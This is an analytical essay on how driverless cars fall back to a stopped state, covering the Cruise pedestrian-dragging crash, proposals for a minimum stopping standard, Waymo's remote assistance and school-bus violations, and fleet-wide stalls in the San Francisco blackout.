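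Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had a more refined version. Cruise (2024) released a report on the San Francisco crash by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The report describes five "degraded states". With minor faults, the car could finish its shift or return to base. With more serious ones, it pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving function, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If it had lost all of that function, it braked quickly in its lane.

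This ranking is sensible, but it is based on what the car can still do, and the danger of stopping also depends on what is around the car. A fallback that looks for a better place to stop needs sensors and usually a map, so it can fail for the same reasons as the driving it replaces.

### The same stop in four places

A road shoulder is the standard example of a good place to stop. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* suggests it for a highway vehicle with a minor sensor fault, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might do better to halt immediately. Even on a shoulder, the risk depends on how long the car stays there. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges a fallback by how often it happens, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. As a rough formula,

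risk per mile = stops per mile × risk per minute in that position × minutes until the car is gone.

If a recovery crew arrives in half the time, the risk halves without any change to the car. A track test of the manoeuvre measures none of these three factors.

A car stopped in a live expressway lane can face a very high risk per minute. Exponent cites research in which drivers took about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. With that delay, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) who brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 125 to 155 metres to stop. If the stationary car is just beyond a bend, the driver may not have that distance. A car with a weakened sensor might be safer continuing slowly to the next exit.

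A car can be stable and stopped on a rail crossing but still be in the path of a train. A train braking from 100 km/h at 1 metre per second squared needs nearly 400 metres to stop, and it cannot steer around the car. The car should therefore clear the tracks before stopping, even if it has a fault that would justify an immediate stop elsewhere.

The car should stay where it is when an injured person is beside it. Pulling over, which is reasonable after a scraped bumper, can kill someone lying under the car.

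Engineers can write a rule for each of these places. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) takes a similar approach, basing the behaviour on the environment and the state of the vehicle. But such rules help only if the ADS can identify which situation it is in, and it may have triggered the fallback because its sensors are unreliable.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

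At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in front of the Cruise car, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of its way before it arrived. But Koopman objects that speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk leaves less time to deal with surprises, and he thinks it may have violated California's traffic rules.

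The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in the Cruise car's lane when that car was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point where it hit her. The Cruise car began braking only a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again about a twentieth of a second later. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

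Whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all is disputed. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman takes this as evidence that the collision was not physically inevitable. That's true, but she had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so the system would have had no time to identify her.

Reacting to the Nissan's collision would have been much easier. That collision happened 2.9 seconds before the second impact, and the speeds in Exponent's analysis imply that the Cruise car was then about 23 metres away. A car travelling at 17.6 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 4.4 metres once the brakes respond. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with these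 figures. The system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would obstruct the Cruise car.

Exponent's timeline is more convincing than its conclusion about what was avoidable. Exponent worked for Cruise, using data that Cruise supplied, and large parts of the published analysis are redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law and policy, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

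### Why the car set off again

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. It cautiously treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian. The tracker classified the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent says this did not affect the response. The response was wrong because the software misjudged where on the car the impact was.

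| Function | What its process model contained | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | An impact on the side of the car | She was in front of the car | The software chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
| Choice of stopping place | The car was not yet somewhere acceptable | It was already in the outermost lane | The car set off again |
| Tracking | No person under the car | Her lower legs were visible to a side camera | The car kept moving |
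| Wheel monitoring | A wheel turning out of step with the others | Her body was resisting the car's movement | The car entered a degraded state and stopped |

The collision detector inferred the location of the impact from the object's last tracked position rather than measuring it directly. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was almost entirely hidden from the lidars that the detector relied on. The lidars picked up only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the tracked position was to the side.

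The second mistake was a wrong label in the stored map for the edge of the outermost lane. With the correct label, the car would have met the location requirement for its pull-over before it moved.

A rule for wheel problems ended the dragging. The software never recognized that a person was under the car. Quinn Emanuel reports that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to stop.

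Existing rules about leaving a minimal risk condition might not have helped. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU law lets a fully automated vehicle leave one only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone, and ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. But in Cruise's design, the car was still on its way to a minimal risk condition when it first stopped.

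### Perception error or interaction

The dragging began with a perception error. If the collision detector had placed the pedestrian in front of the car, the software would have chosen an emergency stop. The map was also wrong, so this was not strictly an interface hazard.

However, part of the perception error was an interface problem. The collision detector needed an accurate position at the moment of contact, and the lidars could not reliably supply one so close to the car. A contract between the two functions would have had to state how close an object could come before its tracked position became unreliable. Engineers could have found the mismatch without staging a crash by comparing the lidars' blind area with the detector's requirements.

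The more serious flaw was in the rule that set the car moving. The software had registered a collision with something it had to treat as a possible pedestrian, then lost track of it. The rule let the car move because the software was not tracking a person. Uber's action suppression in Tempe had delayed braking until the system could confirm a hazard, whereas Cruise's rule allowed movement without confirmation that the hazard was over.

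In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is a command to drive forward when a person may be under the car. Koopman's remedy is accordingly to keep the car still until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

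A rule that keeps the car still after a crash seems better than relying on a more accurate collision detector. Sensors will probably always be at their worst then, with someone against or under the car, and the rule can tolerate poor sensing. However, while a short wait does little harm on a city street with a 25 mph limit, it could kill everyone in the car on a rail crossing.

Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism. Exponent confirms only that the manoeuvre was meant to move the car away from active traffic. If Koopman is right, Cruise created a new hazard while trying to reduce the one posed by stranded cars.

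This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so the company had little warning from its driving record. The day after the crash, its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of people close to or under the car. Senior executives decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's press staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging by that morning. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

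### Smith's minimum standard

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had identified a weakness in SAE International's definition before the crash. In a post for Stanford CIS (2022), he proposed splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the ADS can achieve, given its limits, the state of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is what a properly working ADS should achieve in the same vehicle and surroundings.

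Smith gives three examples. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no ADS could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the ADS may be unable to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can do, but it has still failed, because a working ADS would have reached the shoulder.

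He then sets a minimum standard, under which the vehicle is expected to stop outside any active travel lane unless the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle make that impossible. A developer cannot lower this standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

His main argument concerns the difference between Levels 3 and 4:

1. A Level 4 system can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a Level 3 system may need a person to do it.
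2. Under the current definition, a minimal risk condition can be whatever stop the system is able to make.
3. So any system that reliably stops somewhere is Level 4.
4. But the typical Level 3 car also stops in its lane if the person in the driver's seat does not take over, so Level 3 would have no members.

SAE International has a partial answer, because it classes that Level 3 stop as a failure mitigation strategy, which the vehicle performs rather than the ADS. This avoids the contradiction only by giving identical braking two names. The document is also inconsistent, because it gives the lack of a shoulder as a reason a Level 3 system might not reach a minimal risk condition, yet allows a Level 4 system to reach one by stopping in its path. Smith's argument therefore seems sound as a criticism of the text.

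One objection to the proposal is that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. Smith concedes this but replies that SAE International already draws that line when it defines failure mitigation. Another objection is that the SAE document is a taxonomy, which describes systems and imposes no requirements on them. Smith allows for the floor to go into a different standard instead.

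The Cruise crash suggests a more practical objection. A minimum standard that favours stopping outside active lanes rewards cars for pulling over, and pulling over injured the pedestrian further. Smith's exception for the surroundings would cover a person under the car, so by his standard the car should have stayed put, and it failed. But the standard mainly covers where a car ends up, so it would need a companion rule about when moving is safe. A narrow shoulder beside fast traffic may also be a worse place to stop than a lane on a quiet street, which Smith's separate idea of ranking stopping places could address.

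Smith applies the argument to pauses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after robotaxis stalled during a San Francisco power cut. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that waits for remote help by stopping in an active lane where a human driver would not.

The April 2021 edition appears to be SAE International's current one, and it sets no floor. Smith wrote after the power cut that he had been pushing for a floor for four years, and that the term might soon change to "mitigated risk condition". The new name would at least not imply that the risk is minimal.

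A late amendment to the new global rules for automated driving replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

Reporting requirements still do not account for where the car stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a proposal that SAE submitted in April 2026 on reporting failed fallbacks. According to the proposal's rationale, manufacturers need not report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location, and the regulation does not define an unsafe location. On that reading, a car that stopped on a rail crossing but was not hit by a train would not count as a failed fallback.

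## Remote assistance as part of the driving system

When a driverless car pauses because its software cannot determine how to proceed, a person in an office may help it continue by giving it information or advice without driving it. This is called remote assistance. If that person's answer can set the car moving, they are one of the car's controllers and belong in the control structure, although the companies present remote assistance as a service that supports the driving system from outside.

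In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven developers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, analyses their replies.

### Who controls a robotaxi

Waymo's reply and its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, contain enough detail to draw most of the structure for its fleet.

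| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | Steer, brake and accelerate; request help | Its sensors; answers from agents |
| Remote assistance agent | Answer questions; suggest paths | The car's request and data from the car |
| Event response team | Handle collisions; talk to police and riders; arrange towing | Collision alerts; calls from the scene |
| Police and road staff | Drive or tow the car away | Their own view of the scene; a phone line to Waymo |
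| Waymo's safety committees | Change the software; restrict where the fleet drives | Field monitoring; traffic citations; complaints |
| NHTSA | Demand information; open investigations that can lead to recalls | Crash reports; the company's filings |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The event response team, the most experienced group, works only in the United States.

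Agents answer requests from the cars but do not watch the cars. Each request goes to any free agent with the right certification, who usually deals with it in seconds and then takes one from another car. This is efficient, but it means an agent may not find out how the car used an answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, team leaders review a sample of cases and coach agents monthly. An agent who misunderstands a prompt could therefore repeat the mistake many times before anyone corrects it.

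The arrangement also depends on the car recognizing that it needs help. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in Austin, Texas, during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video in which a woman pleads with the car to move. Bystanders could see the problem immediately but had no quick way to command the car. A police officer scanned a code on its side to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

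### Advice, approval and remote driving

A remote assistance agent can supply a fact (such as whether a road is closed), suggest a path around an obstacle, or approve something the car has proposed. May Mobility's agents, for instance, can approve driving choices that take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour. Approval can remove a restriction that the designers added for safety, even though it seems a smaller intervention than drawing a path.

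In remote driving, a person controls the car's movement directly. Of the seven letters, only Tesla's reports that the company allows it. Tesla's operators can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a member of its event response team prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo had not used the tool outside training. A person who chooses when a car moves and in which direction is close to driving it.

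The distinction matters because a delay affects remote driving and advice differently. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, the delay at which, according to research cited by Markey's office, remote driving can become dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delay. The other companies gave the following figures for the time a message takes in one direction, except Aurora, which gave none:

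| Company | Typical delay | Worst case, if given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |

Markey's office treats the spread as a serious risk and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. When remote staff only give advice, these delays probably matter less than the office suggests. Waymo wrote that a whole request takes "a matter of seconds", so most of the delay is the time someone needs to look at the scene and respond. An extra tenth of a second between the Philippines and Michigan hardly changes the total. A delay of seconds can still matter, because a child walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a traffic lane in less than three seconds.

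Markey's office also criticizes Waymo for letting its agents in the Philippines work with a Philippine driving licence. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. Waymo trains its overseas agents on local road rules. A US licence is some evidence that an agent knows what a yellow bus with flashing red lights means, but not that the agent can see those lights on a screen.

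Working conditions vary as well. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's shifts last seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus that is signaling this way to stop and stay stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

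An empty Waymo car travelling east, towards the bus, in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it did the same.

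Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and none of them had been the first to stop. But the Waymo car had already stopped as the law required, and it passed the bus after asking remote assistance for help.

The NTSB has not established why the agent answered "No", and its account may change. In STPA terms, the agent took an unsafe control action by reporting that the signals were inactive while the bus was loading, and the car took another by driving forward while the stop arms were out. The following scenarios could explain these actions, and some would lead to different remedies.

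The agent's process model may have been wrong because of the traffic. By the time the agent answered, four vehicles had driven past the bus. Someone who had just joined by video link could reasonably take that as a sign that the bus had finished loading. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and an agent who feels hurried has more reason to rely on such a cue.

The agent may also have had a poor view of the bus. The three westbound vehicles passed between the car and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still image or a few frames of video can show them unlit. The car was facing east on a clear January morning, with the sun low. If glare affected its cameras, it would have affected the agent's view too. The NTSB mentions neither glare nor video quality.

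Delayed video is a less likely explanation, at least for this incident. The bus was already loading when the car stopped, and three vehicles went by before the car sent its prompt, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would not have shown the agent a bus with its signals off. The agent was in Michigan, which makes it less plausible that a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed, as Markey's office asks.

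The wording of the prompt would be a problem even with a perfect picture, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it is some other vehicle, that the lights are off, or that the agent cannot see any lights, and each has different consequences for the car. An agent might also take "signals" to mean only the lights and overlook the stop arms.

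The prompt also makes the dangerous answer too easy to give. An agent who misses the lights would naturally answer "No", and in this case the car then moved. If the prompt had been "Are all the red lights off and both stop arms folded in?", an agent who could not see clearly would still have tended to answer "No", but the car would have stayed stopped. Rewording the prompt would not require better cameras or a better-qualified agent.

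Finally, there is the rule the car uses to decide whether to accept an answer. The ADS had stopped for the bus, so it presumably had some evidence of active signals. Because Waymo has not published the rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the ADS gave the agent's answer more weight than that evidence or the evidence was too weak to count.

### What a car must know to reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's ADS acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote, in weaker wording, that its ADS "can" reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths.

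The assurance is believable when a remote agent suggests a path. If the agent draws a route around a parked truck and a cyclist rides into that route, the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and wait, as one of Waymo's cars does in a video the company published. The agent provides information about the truck, but the car doesn't need the agent's help to avoid hitting the cyclist.

The Austin answer was different because it supplied a fact the car had requested. No object blocked the road beside the bus, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. To reject the answer, the ADS would have needed high confidence that the signals were active, and with that confidence it would have had little reason to request help.

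A made-up example shows how narrow the gap is. Suppose the ADS puts the probability that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and treats agents as wrong once in 100 answers, in either direction. After a "No", the probability becomes

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

One word from a fairly reliable person has reduced the ADS's estimate from 90 per cent to 8 per cent. A car that acts on whichever state is more likely would now drive on. If the ADS had started at 99.9 per cent, the same answer would have left the estimate at 91 per cent, and the car could have refused. Under a rule like this, the car rejects a mistaken answer only when it is already almost certain.

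An 8 per cent chance that children are boarding is far too high for the car to drive past, so the designers could set a stricter rule that keeps it stopped until the probability falls below, say, one in 10,000. A second agent with the same accuracy would lower the probability only to about one in 1,100, and that assumes the two agents make mistakes independently, which they would not if both were looking at the same glare.

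Under a simpler constraint, an agent's answer alone could never end a stop for a school bus. The car would also have to detect the lights going out and the arms folding in. However, if a bus broke down with its lights flashing, or the software mistook another vehicle for a school bus, the car would block a lane until somebody resolved the problem. Waymo could send those cases to the event response team instead of letting one quick answer settle them.

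Markey's office concludes that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance. That conclusion is fair when applied to the general claim that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The incident does not contradict Waymo's narrower statement that the ADS can reject suggestions, but a safety case needs to show that the ADS will reject unsafe ones.

The companies' descriptions of service failures have a related gap. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a specialist does not respond, and several others wrote that their vehicles pull over or come to a safe state if the connection fails. These measures deal with missing or late answers, but in Austin the connection worked and the answer that arrived was wrong.

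### Is the help too rare to matter?

The companies' main reply is that agents only advise and the ADS performs the whole driving task. Waymo added that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, that the rate of requests per mile has fallen, and that the car sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently proceed. If so, many requests are double-checks, and counting them would overstate how much the cars depend on agents.

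But none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive help. Motional came closest, writing that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6 per cent now. That is good evidence of progress with obstacles, but it does not show how many interactions there are.

Waymo's staffing figures imply a rough upper limit of 106 seconds of agent time per trip, on average. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, and the fleet makes about 400,000 paid trips in that time. The real figure must be lower, since agents have idle time and some of them deal with collisions or check whether a car is clean. But the limit is consistent with anything from almost no help to several short answers on every trip, so the small workforce does not show that help is rare.

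Even if requests for help are rare, remote assistance could still matter to safety, because cars request help in ambiguous situations, which may be more dangerous than the average mile. Education Week (2026) quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Suppose there are 5,000 a week, that one in 50 leads an agent to answer a question about the bus's signals, and that one answer in 100 wrongly clears the car to go. Remote assistance would then cause the fleet to pass one loading bus a week, even though it caused no such error in the other 4,999 encounters.

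Remote assistance is called "advisory" because the ADS still sends the commands to the wheels, but the agent's answer can matter to safety. When the ADS treats that answer as a fact about the road, the agent is supplying part of the ADS's process model. In a contract, the ADS would assume that the answer is correct, and the developer would have to show how often that assumption holds.

Waymo has taken some steps towards this. It tests and certifies agents for each type of request, retrains them every six months, and in 2025 had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme against an industry best practice. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed its policies and practices followed that best practice. This is useful evidence about training and procedures, but there is still no evidence on what share of answers are wrong for each type of question, or how often the car acted on those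 wrong answers.

Remote assistance can also prevent harm. A person may recognize a hand-written sign or a police officer's gesture that the software has never encountered, and without that help a car might stay stopped in a lane of moving traffic. Removing remote agents would not obviously make the cars safer. The case for including them in the hazard analysis is the same as for the brakes, since both are useful and can contribute to a collision.

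### The recall and the violations after it

The Austin incident came after Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving so many miles.

Waymo's explanation of the cause, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), did not involve remote assistance. The ADS had a feature to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, which had been present for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, then changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified a car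 waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

This resembles the aircraft example in which a changed "flaps extended" signal affected every function that used it. Getting out of a bus's way is sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better on average, but the hazard arose when one used the other's output. This would be a clear interface hazard if both met their specifications, but Waymo's filing lacks the detail to establish that.

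Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company's Field Safety Committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

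Meanwhile, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so and noted that the district had documented 19 violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined the district's request because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

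The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's total at 24 by mid-January, five more than about seven weeks earlier. That period included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, so the rate had not clearly fallen. In Atlanta, schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week.

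At least one of the later violations seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January the car stayed still for the bus, as the recall fix intended, until the remote agent's answer arrived. The fix may therefore have worked, with the car passing the bus anyway because Waymo had addressed one cause of the hazard but not another. An STPA that started from the hazard of passing a loading bus would have listed every controller able to cause it, including the remote agent. The NTSB may still find that the software played a larger part than its preliminary account suggests.

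In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks when a company should stop operating while it looks for a third. He lists milder options than a complete halt, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from school buses. Waymo can impose such limits. According to a later recall report filed with NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving in 2026 after problems around construction zones. It began to lift the restriction on 25 June, after it had started to update the software. It could have restricted driving during school hours in Austin in the same way.

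Koopman also estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses may be ten times worse than human drivers'. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not show the calculation, so it deserves little weight. His point about software versions is stronger. If the fault was new in the autumn of 2025, the millions of miles driven before it were evidence about different software and did not predict how the new release would behave around buses. Waymo's explanation of the August release supports this.

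On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The regulator will try to determine what caused the incidents.

The query does not establish that the fix failed, because the faulty release had been widely in use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the cars drove for much longer afterwards. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the weekly rate dropped. But incidents clearly continued after the fix, and Waymo had told the public in December that its changes were enough.

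Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on somebody recording the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's reports come mainly from cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's depend on people who happen to see a violation.

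A more informative figure would be the number of violations per thousand encounters with a loading bus, separated by software version and by whether an agent had answered a question. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it should be able to calculate this rate. NHTSA withholds even the total number of incidents from its public summary as confidential.

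## Failures shared across a robotaxi fleet

Cars in a robotaxi fleet share remote agents, software, maps, mobile networks, cloud servers, depots and towing crews. Any of these can produce a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several vehicles that engineers had assumed would fail independently. For example, when agents are too busy to answer, every car waiting for them stays where it is. An agent's mistake can also affect a single car, as in Austin, where a wrong answer sent one past a school bus.

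### Why fleet risk is more than the sum

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each is stalled for one hour in every 1,000. On average, one car is stalled at any time. If the cars stall independently, ten or more will be stalled at once for about one hour in ten million.

Now suppose that every stall comes from a shared server, which fails for one hour in every 1,000. Each car's record and the average of one stalled car stay the same, but about every six weeks all 1,000 cars stop together for an hour.

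A fleet's average number of stalls is the sum of its cars' averages, but the harm also depends on how many cars stall at once. Other drivers can steer around one stalled car, and one tow truck can remove it. Ten stalled together can close a street, and a thousand would also overwhelm towing crews and phone lines. A safety case that reports only stalls per car or per mile doesn't show whether cars stall separately or together.

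A long driving record contains less evidence about shared failures than its mileage suggests. A thousand cars driving for a year provide 1,000 car-years of evidence about brakes, but only one year of evidence about the server they all use. Shared failures are also a problem for two perception channels, where even a small share of failures common to both can dominate the risk.

### The San Francisco blackout

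On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car could also ask a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed, and it then waited for an answer.

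Most of the timeline below comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on the records of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. The time of the power failure comes from Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

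| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 1:09 p.m. | Power outages begin |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
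| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, about two per car and at least 53 hours in total. In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some later accounts, including SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

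Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and for other drivers' erratic behaviour, so it overstates the problem at dark signals. The city identified 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but this is an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four.

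The company's phone line for first responders was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency number received about 40 per cent more calls than usual that day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's co-chief executive and asked the company to get its cars off the road immediately.

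Waymo should have expected the problem with the phone line. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account of the 5 p.m. surge supports this, since the cars could cross dark signals but were waiting for human confirmation. But the surge can't explain why a Waymo car was in the firefighters' way at the substation more than two and a half hours earlier, when by Waymo's account its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals.

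### What Smith suspected

Soon after the blackout, Smith offered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disabled wireless communications, so the cars could not receive help. Agents might have been able to reach the cars but not to suggest anything the cars would accept. Or Waymo might have sorted, queued and assigned requests poorly once they exceeded the agents' capacity, making delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would cause.

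According to Waymo's later filing, agents were still answering, but more slowly than usual, so a complete loss of communications is unlikely. The filing is consistent with an overloaded queue but does not describe how Waymo ranked requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it was creating a "triage-type" system for prioritizing operational problems. That is consistent with Smith's suspicion, though Waymo might have been improving a system that already worked fairly well.

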